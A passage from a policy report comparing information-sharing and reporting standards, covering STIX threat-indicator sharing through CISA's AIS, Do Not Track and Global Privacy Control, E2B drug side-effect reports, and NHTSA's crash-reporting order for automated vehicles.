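  "created": "2026-11-03T09:15:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-11-03T09:15:00.000Z",
  "name": "Server that controls ExampleBot",
  "pattern": "[ipv4-addr:value = '203.0.113.45']",
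  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-11-03T09:00:00Z"
}
```

A firewall that reads this can block traffic to the address without waiting for an analyst. A second object would describe the ExampleBot malware, and a third, of type "relationship", would link the two by their identifiers. A set of STIX objects linked this way forms a graph that connects an attacker to its tools and targets.

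STIX 1 used XML. Its documents nested one description inside another and relied on a separate language, CybOX, for details such as addresses and files. STIX 2 switched to JSON, which is lighter and now preferred by most programmers. It also made each description a separate object, so a sender can correct an indicator without resending the malware description. OASIS merged CybOX into STIX 2.0 in 2017.

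A TAXII server offers collections of STIX objects over HTTPS. A client can fetch everything added to a collection since its last request, and a member with permission can add its own objects.

The new version improved the format but forced existing users to upgrade. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, introduced STIX 2.1 in its own sharing service in March 2022 and kept the old version running until May 2023. In 2025, its officials were still reporting patchy support from security vendors. Without that support, a firewall cannot act on the indicators its owner receives in the latest STIX format.

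### How much was shared

CISA's service, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), has offered free exchange of indicators and defensive measures since 2016. Companies, government agencies and foreign partners can join, and a White House memorandum that year told federal agencies to take part. DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives the figures by year:

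| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | – |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
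| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

The volume of data shared through AIS hardly tracked the number of participants, evidently because most had joined to receive data. In 2021 half the participants left, but the volume fell by only 18%. In 2022 participation fell by a tenth, while the volume fell by 92% because one federal agency stopped contributing. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the agency had unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS.

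The recovery in 2024 also came mostly from one contributor, a security platform that joined in March and passed on indicators from its customers. It supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the collection for federal agencies, or about 4.4 million entries in each. The near-identical numbers suggest that the annual total counts many of the same indicators twice. Without this contributor, the 2024 total would have been roughly 1.5 million, an increase of about 40% on 2023 instead of nearly 900%.

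More data did not make the service much more useful, even in its best years. DHS Office of Inspector General (2020) found limited progress on information quality and blamed how few participants shared indicators, delays in receiving the standards, and a shortage of staff. DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) again found growth in participation and limited progress on quality. According to The Record, the auditors' 2024 report added that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

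CISA's officials told the auditors that users objected more to the poor sorting of indicators than to their volume. A hospital with little storage on its firewalls needs indicators of the threats most likely to affect hospitals, and may ignore a feed that does not identify them. CISA now attaches an opinion score to entries so that users can filter out doubtful ones. Of the 135 participants the auditors approached, ten answered their questions. All ten were private organisations, and they found AIS useful.

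Measurements outside AIS show similar weaknesses. Jin, Kim and colleagues, in *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence*, collected about 6 million STIX objects that ten public sources released between October 2014 and April 2023. They compared the objects with other security databases to judge their timeliness, coverage and accuracy. Sharing grew steadily, but the volume remained low relative to the threats in circulation. Malware signatures and web addresses made up more than 90% of the data, so most contributors used little of STIX's vocabulary for describing attackers and campaigns.

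About 72% of the web addresses were shared at least as early as they appeared on VirusTotal, a widely used scanning service, which is early enough to help defenders. Malware signatures arrived much later. Of the objects describing attackers, 19% contained incorrect information, and only 0.09% of indicators included a rule that security software could use to detect an attack. All of this data was public, and companies may keep better material for private groups.

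Adding members is not enough either. *Helping hands*, by Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, tracked a volunteer group of over 4,000 people who shared threats related to COVID-19. The group mostly collected data that the industry already had. Its automatic quality checks relied on VirusTotal, so they often rejected new domains that members submitted. The group did better on its original subject, as existing detection systems covered only 25.1% of its COVID-related domains when it listed them, compared with 58.4% of all the domains on its list. A sharing group can therefore find new threats, provided its checks don't reject whatever established services haven't yet detected.

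### Free riders and legal protection

The common explanation for this pattern is that contributors take the risk while others get the benefit. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, one finds a malicious address. Publishing it saves the other 99 companies $500 each, a total of $49,500. The finder spends $4,000 checking the data and removing private details, and faces another $6,000 in expected legal and reputational costs. The group gains $39,500 overall, but the finder loses $10,000, and it would receive the other members' data even if it published nothing.

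Congress tried to reduce the legal part of that cost with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share threat indicators with the government or each other. In the example, the finder would still be $4,000 out of pocket even with full protection, because the Act doesn't pay anyone to share.

The AIS figures fit this limited role. The protection stayed in force from December 2015 to September 2025, while participation tripled and then fell by two-thirds, so something else must have driven most of the change. Federal agencies don't face a company's commercial risks, yet CISA reported that they too were reluctant to contribute. Some didn't want to spend staff time preparing data for outsiders, and others doubted they had anything unusual to offer. AIS also hides the source of each indicator, which should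 reduce the risk to a contributor's reputation.

Legal risk may still affect what companies share. An indicator describes the attacker and reveals little about the victim's mistakes, unlike a full account of a break-in or an AI incident report, which a later section discusses. Public STIX data consists mostly of web addresses and malware signatures, which is consistent with companies sharing what exposes them least. But these are also the easiest items to collect automatically, so the pattern doesn't show whether legal risk is the reason.

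Some companies also have a commercial reason to withhold data. *Sharing Is Caring*, by Jesus, Bains and Chang, points out that specialised businesses produce nearly all threat feeds and profit from not publishing their findings quickly. Such a business can sell data in STIX format and still give almost nothing to a public service. In that case, open sharing fails, but the format succeeds because customers can use the data in any compatible tool.

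The Act expired at the end of September 2025, and short extensions and further lapses have followed. These lapses provide an unplanned test of how much the legal protection matters. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the current extension ends on 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives included a ten-year renewal in its annual defence bill, but the Senate's version has none. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include limits on government pressure over online speech.

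Thirty-five business groups wrote to Congress in November supporting the ten-year renewal. They argued that AI systems now find and exploit software flaws so fast that defenders need legal certainty to share information in time. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing so far, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting.

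Daniel's evidence is limited because the lapses were short and companies could hope that Congress would restore the protection retroactively, as one Senate bill proposed. His group, the Alliance, also requires its members to contribute data, so a company that stopped sharing would risk losing access to everyone else's data. AIS participants, by contrast, can receive indicators for free without contributing any.

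## Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control: a similar signal without and with legal force

The American law on threat sharing protected companies that chose to share but did not require them to. Web privacy shows more clearly what a legal duty adds, because browsers have sent websites two nearly identical signals, one voluntary and one that several US states enforce. Both express a visitor's wish to limit what advertising companies learn about them. The main browsers began adding Do Not Track (DNT) in 2011, and the group in charge of it closed in 2019 because too few companies had acted on the signal. Global Privacy Control (GPC) appeared in 2020, and several companies that failed to honour it have since paid more than $1 million each.

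### P3P: privacy codes that nobody checked

An earlier web standard had already shown that compliance can be empty. In 2002 W3C published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which let websites describe their privacy policies in a form that browsers could read. A site could send a summary of its policy in short codes with each cookie, a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser and can use to recognise that browser later. Microsoft's Internet Explorer read these codes and, by default, rejected cookies from third parties (companies other than the site on the screen) that came without any.

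Sites therefore had a strong reason to send codes but little reason to make them accurate. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) examined the codes of 33,139 websites and found errors at 11,176 of those sites, or about 34%. The software used could detect only invalid, missing or contradictory codes, so the real number was probably higher. Amazon sent a single made-up code, "AMZN", and in 2009 Facebook had sent only "HONK". Internet Explorer ignored codes it didn't recognise, and it let through cookies from 98% of the sites with faulty codes.

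Many sites had copied their codes. Microsoft's own support pages recommended an invalid set to fix a cookie problem, and that set appeared 2,756 times. Another 4,360 sites used a set from a blog post that promised to get cookies past any privacy setting. That set had no detectable errors, but when Leon and colleagues checked 30 of these sites by hand, only 15 had a readable privacy policy, and none of those policies matched the codes. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, yet by 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had never acted against a false one.

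### Two headers

DNT and GPC reverse the direction of P3P, because the browser states what the user wants. This is a request with DNT switched on, from W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019):

```
GET /something/here HTTP/1.1
Host: example.com
DNT: 1
```

With GPC, the same request looks like this:

```
GET /something/here HTTP/1.1
Host: example.com
Sec-GPC: 1
```

Browsers also let scripts in a web page read each signal, so an advertising script can check it without seeing the header.

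| | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|
| Header | DNT: 1 | Sec-GPC: 1 |
| Property that scripts can read | navigator.doNotTrack | navigator.globalPrivacyControl |
| Other values | 0, meaning that the user allows tracking | None; sites treat any other value as no signal |
| Where a site declares its support | /.well-known/dnt/ | /.well-known/gpc.json |

Beyond the header itself, DNT let a site report its tracking status in a reply and ask the browser to store an exception if the user agreed to tracking. GPC omits most of this. With either signal, though, the basic job for a site's engineers is to check for a "1" and change how the site handles the visitor's data.

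In W3C TAG's *WG New Spec* (2026), the record of a technical review of GPC, one reviewer asked how GPC differs functionally from DNT. Another replied that GPC "has a law that it is directly attached to".

### The committee that could not agree on tracking

Browser makers were adding Do Not Track before anyone had agreed what a site should do on receiving the signal. W3C formed its Tracking Protection Working Group in September 2011. According to LWN, Microsoft and Apple had already added the signal to their browsers in spring 2011, and Google added it to Chrome in November 2012.

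The group included companies that earned money from tracking, browser makers, and critics of both. Its contributors came from Adobe, Apple, Disney, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Yahoo, as well as Stanford University and the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. Two advertising trade bodies, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA) and the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), also took part. The early editors of the compliance rules included two people from Google and two from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties organisation.

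The W3C group eventually defined tracking as collecting data about a user's activity across "multiple distinct contexts" and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context it came from. Suppose someone with DNT switched on reads a travel article on a news site and later visits a recipe site, and both sites carry code from the same advertising company. Under W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), the company could not link the two visits to build a profile, but the news site could still use its own records to recommend more travel articles. Advertising companies could also keep some data for billing, security, debugging and limiting how often a person saw the same advert.

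The DAA wanted a much narrower rule. According to the law firm Perkins Coie (2013), the DAA's proposal would have limited how companies kept the addresses of pages a person visited, but let them go on using general interests inferred from those visits. In the example, the advertising company could still have labelled the reader "interested in travel" and shown holiday adverts beside the recipes. The DAA defined tracking as keeping a detailed browsing history, while its opponents also objected to the profile that companies drew from that history.

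In July 2013, the group's co-chairs rejected the DAA's text as a basis for further work. Schunter and Swire's *Explanatory Memorandum* addressed disputes over unique identifiers, short-term data collection, and exceptions for market research and product development. By then the members had exchanged thousands of emails and met in person eight times.

They also fought over the default setting. In 2012 Microsoft announced that its next version of Internet Explorer would have DNT switched on from the start, and advertising groups objected. A change to the Apache web server from that period made it discard the signal from Microsoft's new browser. SuikaWiki, a web-technology reference site, lists the change with the title "Apache does not tolerate deliberate abuse of open standards". W3C agreed with the critics, and its specification required a deliberate choice by the user, because a signal sent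 for everyone would not show what any user wanted.

That argument was reasonable, but the default also determined how much money sites would lose by honouring the signal. Suppose a site has 100 million advert views a year and earns $6 more per thousand views when it can track the viewer. If 10% of views carry the signal, honouring it costs the site $60,000 a year. If a popular browser's default raises the share to 60%, the cost rises to $360,000.

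The DAA left the W3C Do Not Track working group in September 2013. In a letter published by AdExchanger, the DAA said that the group could not produce a workable standard and that it would set up its own forum. Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group* notes that the DAA already ran an opt-out system based on an icon in adverts, and that some other advertising associations stayed in the group. The NAI later called for an end to the process.

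W3C asked the remaining participants what to do. According to a press report republished by Consumer Watchdog, 20 said the work was not in their interests, and 17 of those preferred to stop. In response to a further question, 26 opposed the leaders' plan for continuing. In comments that Consumer Watchdog also republished, advertisers and some privacy advocates wanted to stop, while Microsoft wanted to continue.

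W3C continued, and in April 2016 it published the compliance rules as a candidate standard, the stage at which it seeks working implementations. A new charter took effect in 2017, and Schunter, by then the only chair, told members that enforcement was outside the group's scope. The group tried to adapt DNT to Europe's consent rules, but adoption still did not follow. The group closed on 17 January 2019, as Jia (2019) announced for W3C.

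Sites could ignore the Do Not Track signal because neither the specification nor the law required them to obey it. The specification defined the header and left sites' duties to separate "compliance regimes". A California law, which Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) quote in *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals*, a presentation to the state's privacy regulator, required sites that tracked people to disclose how they responded to the signal. A site could comply by stating that it did nothing in response. That may even have been safer than promising to honor the signal, because the FTC can punish a company for breaking a privacy promise.

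### Capture, disagreement or missing incentives

The advertising industry tried to steer the standard. Its proposal would have preserved the most valuable part of its business, and it lost little during the years of argument because tracking continued. But the industry probably never controlled the committee, which rejected the proposal, and the proposal's main sponsor left. Advertisers' real power was that they could decline to follow whatever standard W3C published.

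Honest disagreement explains more of the delay. Members disagreed about what "tracking" should mean, and industry itself was split over defaults, with Microsoft and the advertisers on opposite sides. The commercial stakes were also large, which fits the statistical research on slow standards committees covered in a later section. But disagreement cannot be the whole explanation, because the group did settle on a definition and a set of rules, and companies still did not adopt them.

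The members' last argument was about who was to blame. In October 2018 Schunter told the group by email that ordinary sites were not the main bottleneck and pointed to third parties. The specification's editor, Roy Fielding, replied that more than enough sites had implemented DNT to move it forward. O'Neill (2018), another member, agreed with Fielding about the sites and blamed both third parties and browser makers, saying the browser makers had not built the interface for recording consent. He wrote that tens of millions of browsers were still sending the header.

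The evidence best supports missing incentives as the reason Do Not Track stalled. In the adoption condition from the first section, *p* was close to zero because users could not easily tell whether a site obeyed the signal, and no regulator could fine it for refusing. The cost to the advertising company was immediate. The DAA left before the rules were final, so a weaker definition might have attracted more adopters, but it would have done so by asking them to change less.

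### How California made a similar signal binding

California created a legal right to opt out of data sales before anyone designed GPC. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018 let residents tell a business not to sell their personal information, and later amendments covered sharing it for targeted advertising. To use that right, residents had to find an opt-out link on every site. In April 2020 a coalition that included Mozilla, the privacy-focused browser makers Brave and DuckDuckGo, researchers and two newspapers proposed GPC to send the request automatically. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, California's requirement to honour such signals took effect in January 2021.

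The regulation removed most of the questions the DNT group had fought over. The CCPA already defined selling and sharing, so W3C did not have to negotiate the meaning of compliance with the companies that would bear the cost. The state also did not have to wait for a finished standard. The version in CalPrivacy's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) requires only that a signal be in a format that businesses commonly use and recognise, and it gives the GPC header as an example. On defaults, it requires the maker of the browser or tool to make clear to users, in its settings or its public statements, that the signal opts them out.

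W3C adopted GPC as official work only in November 2024, more than two years after the first penalty, and it is still a draft. W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025) lists editors from Wesleyan University, Brave, Consumer Reports and The Washington Post. One of them, Justin Brookman, had co-chaired the DNT group. Because state law gives GPC its force, no advertising trade body could stop it by withdrawing from the standards group.

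The first penalty came in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the California attorney general's case over GPC opt-outs. The next came almost three years later, in a case against the health site Healthline. Investigators opted out of tracking there by banner, link and GPC together, and still counted 118 advertising cookies. In September 2025, California, Colorado and Connecticut began a joint search for sites that ignored GPC. Digital Compliance Bureau's *California Opt-Out Fines* covers the two latest settlements, which concern opt-outs in general.

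| Date | Company | Amount | Enforcer in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora | $1.2 million | Attorney general |
| July 2025 | Healthline | $1.55 million | Attorney general |
| September 2025 | Tractor Supply | $1.35 million | Privacy agency |
| February 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million | Attorney general |
| March 2026 | PlayOn Sports | $1.1 million | Privacy agency |
| November 2026 | Hertz | $1.55 million | Privacy agency |
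| November 2026 | Filson | $218,000 | Privacy agency |

For the hypothetical site above, a 5% yearly chance of a penalty the size of Sephora's would cost $60,000 a year on average, the same as honouring the signal for 10% of its views. A site that thinks its chance of a penalty is below 5% would still expect to save money by ignoring the signal.

### How many sites comply

Researchers usually test compliance by turning GPC on, visiting sites and reading their consent strings, which are short codes that record, for advertising companies, whether a visitor has opted out. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, visited 11,708 sites three times between December 2023 and April 2024. They counted a site as compliant only if every such record it kept showed the opt-out. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*,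 tested 7,896 sites from California in August 2025 and reported separate results for an older and a newer industry string.

Two companies checked for trackers and cookies instead. DataGrail, which sells privacy software, looked for trackers that kept running after an opt-out. The auditing firm webXray looked for advertising cookies on 7,634 popular sites, and PPC Land reported the results. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out that webXray sells its tool both to businesses and to lawyers looking for privacy violations.

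| Test | Date | What counted as a pass | Sites that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausladen and colleagues | December 2023 | Opt-out in every record | 44% |
| Hausladen and colleagues | April 2024 | Opt-out in every record | 45% |
| Aziz and Wilson | August 2025 | Opt-out in older string | 46.6% |
| Aziz and Wilson | August 2025 | Opt-out in newer string | 47.2% |
| DataGrail | 2025 | No trackers after opt-out | 37% |
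| webXray | March 2026 | No advertising cookies | 45% |

In each test, at least half of the sites that could be judged failed, years after the duty began. Change over time is harder to interpret. An earlier study found a pass rate of only 15% for the newer string in April 2024, and that rate tripled in 16 months. Most of those months fell between the Sephora and Healthline settlements, so software suppliers catching up with a new format may explain more of the rise than fear of penalties. The failure rate DataGrail measured fell from 75% in 2023 to 63% in 2025.

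A site can set the correct string without changing anything else. The header reaches the site's own server, and the site must then pass the request to its advertising partners. In Aziz and Wilson's first test, which involved no opt-out, 82.7% of the advertising companies never received either string. Depending on the opt-out method, 57–64% of sites loaded fewer tracking pixels (invisible images that report a visit), but only 5–7% stopped loading them altogether.

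These figures somewhat overstate illegal conduct. The CCPA does not ban cookies, and it lets a site send data to a "service provider" whose contract forbids other uses of that data. Outsiders cannot see those contracts. Google, for example, says it switches to non-personalised adverts when it receives GPC from users in the relevant states, so a Google cookie alone doesn't prove a violation.

To make compliance easier to see, California has required sites since January 2026 to confirm on the page that they have honoured the signal, but *GPC Opt Out* (Grigsby, 2026) found many of the notices confusing. Another weakness is that some sites load their consent software after the trackers it is meant to control. On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026), the state's privacy agency, proposed rules that would name GPC and make businesses honour it before they deploy trackers that sell or share data. The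 agency will take comments until 20 January 2027.

Browsers have adopted GPC more slowly than they adopted DNT. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo send it, but as of August 2026 Chrome, Safari and Edge had no built-in setting for it. In January 2026, a developer proposed a prototype for Chromium, the software underneath Chrome (Czarnecki, *Intent to Prototype*, 2026). California's Opt Me Out Act requires browsers to offer the setting from 1 January 2027. The Markup expects the change to help people across the country (*Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse*, 2025).

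Compliance will also cost more as more people send the signal. If the share of the hypothetical site's views with GPC rose from 10% to 30%, the yearly cost of honouring it would rise from $60,000 to $180,000. The yearly chance of a $1.2 million penalty would then have to be 15% for the expected penalty to equal that cost, unless penalties grew with the number of people affected.

### Limits of the comparison

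DNT would have stopped most third parties from collecting data that linked a person's visits across sites. GPC limits the sale and sharing of data, and an advertising company can still receive some of it as a service provider. This lighter restriction may partly explain GPC's greater success. GPC also arrived when many sites already had consent software, which made it easier to support.

Nobody appears to have measured responses to DNT with the methods now used for GPC. O'Neill counted several thousand sites that had implemented DNT by 2018, while the W3C review of GPC cites over 385,000 that had declared support for GPC by August 2026. But the file a site uses to declare support shows only that its operator knows about the signal. A better test would send both signals to the same sites, or send GPC from states that do and do not require sites to honour it.

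Google's rollout of GPC support is close to such a test. Google has extended its automatic response to GPC state by state, adding Delaware and Oregon in November 2025 and three more states before their privacy laws took effect in January 2026. The company, the header and the engineering stayed the same, so the law is the most likely reason for the timing.

The law's reach is also limited. The CCPA covers businesses with at least $25 million in yearly revenue, those that sell or share the data of at least 100,000 Californians, and those that earn half their revenue from selling such data. GPC's supporters count at least five states that require sites to honour it, and some compliance trackers list twelve. W3C's reviewers worried that tying the signal so closely to American law could limit its use elsewhere. The European Commission proposed a legal basis for browser privacy signals, but in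 June 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, dropped the proposal from its version of the bill. Unless the European Parliament restores it, European law will not specifically require sites to obey GPC.

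## Mandatory incident reports for medicines and automated vehicles

Regulators can require companies to report harm in a set format, as they do for the side effects of medicines and for crashes of cars that partly or wholly drive themselves. Drug companies have had an international format for such reports since 1997, and US carmakers and self-driving firms have reported crashes on a government form since 2021. Regulators use both sets of records to find dangerous products, but both have large gaps, mainly because a company can report only the incidents it learns about.

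### One side-effect report in the E2B format

The drug format, E2B, comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which medicines regulators and drug-industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States set up in 1990. E2B covers the individual case safety report, which describes one patient's suspected reaction to a medicine. The person reporting doesn't have to prove that the medicine caused the reaction.

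Suppose a pharmacist in Ohio phones a company, Example Pharma, about a woman who developed jaundice (yellow skin, often from liver trouble) four weeks after starting its new drug, Examplin. The company first checks that the report is valid. ICH (2013) requires an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, at least one suspected drug and at least one reaction. The patient's age or sex alone is enough to make her identifiable. Because the requirements are minimal, a report can serve as an early warning even when most of the details are missing.

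The company then fills in the main blocks of the current version, E2B(R3). All the values here are made up except the reaction codes.

| Block | Content |
|---|---|
| C: case, reporter and sender | Case US-EXAMPLEPHARMA-2026-004417; US pharmacist; received 2 November 2026 |
| D: patient | Woman, 58 |
| E: reactions | Jaundice (10023126), serious, hospital stay; nausea (10028813), not serious |
| F: tests | Bilirubin 6.2 mg/dL |
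| G: drugs | Examplin 20 mg daily, suspected, stopped; ibuprofen, not suspected |
| H: narrative | The course of the illness in free text, with the company's comments |

ICH tells senders to put all available information into the coded fields, so the narrative should add to those fields rather than replace them. Example Pharma's database turns the fields into an XML file and sends it to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company has 15 days to submit the report because the jaundice is serious and the drug's label doesn't mention it.

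The reaction codes come from MedDRA, a medical dictionary that ICH created for regulators. If one doctor writes "jaundice" and another writes "icterus", an older word for the same condition, MedDRA groups both under one preferred term. It groups preferred terms into broader categories, up to whole organ systems, so an analyst can search for one reaction or for all liver problems.

This coding also helps regulators spot possible side effects even though nobody reports the patients who took a drug without trouble. Suppose 20 of 400 reports on Examplin (5%) mention jaundice, compared with 1% of reports on all other drugs. Jaundice is then five times as common in Examplin's reports, which gives a regulator a reason to look closer. Regulators can make this comparison without knowing how many people took Examplin, though it can't give a patient's actual risk. The comparison would fail if every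 company described jaundice in its own words.

The case number in block C is the worldwide unique identifier, and anyone who passes the case on must keep it. If Example Pharma also sends the report to European regulators, they and the FDA can tell that they have the same case. When the woman recovers, the company sends a complete new version with the same number and a later date.

The identifier works less well when two sources report the same case separately. If the patient's daughter also reports the jaundice directly to FDA, her report gets its own number. E2B has fields for a case's other numbers and for linked reports, but the company can fill them in only if it knows about the daughter's report. Otherwise FDA has to compare ages, drugs and dates, and if an age is missing, it may not spot the match and would then count one case as two.

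### Why one format took three decades

Drug companies wanted a common format because they sell the same product in many countries and must report the same serious case to several regulators. Without a common format, staff would have to retype each case for each regulator's form. Regulators wanted to pool reports because a rare side effect may appear only a few times in any one country.

Most terms in the first section's adoption condition favoured E2B. The law already required companies to report, so a shared format exposed little that they could otherwise have kept secret, and no drug company earned money from customers tied to its private report format. Yet the US made the current version compulsory only this year. The dates come from ICH, the European Union's medicines agency (EMA, 2013) and FDA.

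| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 1997 | ICH approves E2B |
| November 2000 | ICH modifies it; this version later takes the name R2 |
| May 2005 | ICH consults on a major revision |
| June 2013 | European regulators adopt the revision, R3 |
| June 2014 | FDA issues a rule requiring electronic reports on marketed drugs |
| January 2024 | FDA begins to accept R3 for marketed drugs |
| April 2026 | FDA requires R3 for safety reports from commercial clinical trials |
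| October 2026 | FDA requires R3 for marketed drugs |

The last date applies to companies that send files directly from their own databases. FDA's *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports* (2026) set it at 1 October, six months later than FDA had recommended. Companies without software for this can still type their reports into a web form.

R2 recorded whether the whole case was serious, while R3 records this for each reaction. An R2 report of the Examplin case would have marked the whole case serious, including the woman's nausea, so an analyst converting it to R3 could not tell from that field which of her two reactions put her in hospital. R3 also has new and expanded fields and carries attachments inside the report. To switch to R3, companies therefore had to change their databases, their staff's working rules and their links to every regulator.

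Regulators switched to R3 at different times. The EU made it compulsory in June 2022, so a company that sold drugs in the EU and the US could spend more than four years producing R3 for the EU and R2 for the US. While R2 still worked, no single regulator gained much by switching quickly. FDA slides from this period list the date for retiring R2 as still to be decided. FDA did have reason to improve how it handled trial reports, a process it called "inefficient and labor intensive", according to RAPS (2024), an association of regulatory professionals.

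The shared format still lets each region add its own fields and terms, and FDA has done so, according to *FDA´s Implementation Guide for ICH E2B (R3)*. ICH also has to keep clarifying what the common fields mean. According to *Updated ICH E2B(R3) Q&As on ICRs*, a working group finished its first set of answers to companies' questions in November 2014 and has updated them since. One later question was how to record which dose in a vaccination series came before the reaction.

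### The reports that never arrive

US law requires drug companies to report adverse reactions, but reporting is mostly voluntary for doctors and patients. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reports with reactions found by other means. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Among studies of particular serious reactions, the median was 85%.

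These figures explain much of the value of pooling. Suppose a reaction strikes one patient in 10,000, and 50,000 people in one country take the drug. Five will have the reaction. If 6% of cases are reported, the regulator should expect 0.3 reports, so it will probably see none. Twenty such countries would have 100 cases and about six reports between them, which could be enough to start an inquiry.

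Reports that do arrive often lack detail. Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist (2014), in *vigiGrade*, scored 3.3 million reports in the World Health Organization's database for details such as the patient's age, the dose and the time between the first dose and the reaction. Only about 13% counted as well documented. Software can reject reports that lack a country code, because the sender always knows it, but rejecting those that lack a start date for the drug would lose warnings from pharmacists who don't know the date.

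US drug companies must investigate serious, unexpected reactions and report what they find, so they have a reason to call back a pharmacist who reports one. The federal crash-reporting order places no such duty on carmakers.

### Recorders that a carmaker may leave out

Most cars have an event data recorder, usually part of the airbag controller, that saves a few seconds of data around a crash. A US rule from 2006, which covers cars built since September 2012, lists 15 items that a recorder must save, including the car's speed, brake and accelerator use, whether the driver's seat belt was fastened, and when the airbags deployed. The rule also sets the units and precision of the data and requires carmakers to ensure that a tool for reading it is on sale.

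The law makes the data from vehicle recorders comparable, but it does not require carmakers to install them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, proposed that requirement in 2012 but dropped it in 2019 because carmakers were by then voluntarily installing recorders in nearly all new light vehicles.

The original rule specified five seconds of speed data before a crash, at two readings a second. In December 2024 NHTSA raised this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second for later models, which increases the total from about 10 readings to about 200. Investigators can use these readings to see when a driver braked. But the federal list has no item for whether the car was steering itself, and the data stays in the car until someone connects the tool to retrieve it.

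### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA therefore needed another way to learn about crashes involving automation. In June 2021 it issued Standing General Order 2021-01 and served it on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). They included carmakers and makers of robotics, electronics and ride-hailing software.

The order covers two kinds of technology. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all of the driving, at least in some conditions. A crash counts if either kind was on at any point from 30 seconds before it. The current thresholds are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025):

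| Deadline | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | The same, or any vehicle towed away |
| 15th of the next month | None | Other crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000, or with less damage if the car struck something or was the only vehicle |

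A company that reports late or leaves out information can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA has changed these terms repeatedly. The first version required reports of serious crashes within 24 hours. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) explains that a 2023 amendment added a five-day report for less serious crashes and redefined when a system counts as "engaged". The third amendment, in force since June 2025, ended the 24-hour reports and added the $1,000 threshold. It also stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed.

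If another driver bumps a robotaxi at a red light and causes $800 of damage, the robotaxi company no longer has to report the crash, as it did before June 2025. It would still have to report the crash if the robotaxi had rolled into the other car. A fall in the number of reported crashes after June 2025 could therefore come entirely from the new rules.

Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, welcomed NHTSA's decision to keep the order but said the amendment did little about companies that under-report. In NHTSA's view, reports of minor collisions rarely contain anything it can act on. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates 9,574 reports and updates a year at about two hours each, for a total of 19,208 hours, down from 31,319 under the earlier terms. That averages about 175 hours for each of the 110 companies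 NHTSA expects to report, a small amount of work for a carmaker. The companies have objected more strongly to exposure.

### What crash counts leave out

NHTSA requires these reports to spot possible defects early and investigate them. It says Level 2 reports have informed many investigations. The order does not require some of the information that outsiders need for several kinds of comparison they want to make.

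The largest gap in the federal data is distance, because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose one robotaxi firm has 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another has 10 crashes in 1 million. The smaller firm crashes five times as often per mile, but the federal data would show only that the larger firm had four times as many crashes. Correcting for this requires mileage from another source. That is available for Waymo, whose cars had driven over 127 million miles according to Fortune (2026).

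NHTSA has refused to add mileage to the reports. It says the order isn't meant to support "apples-to-apples" scorecards and that it can ask for mileage during an investigation. It also turned down requests to collect near-misses, citing the extra work for companies, and requests to have the reports verified, saying that checks would delay them.

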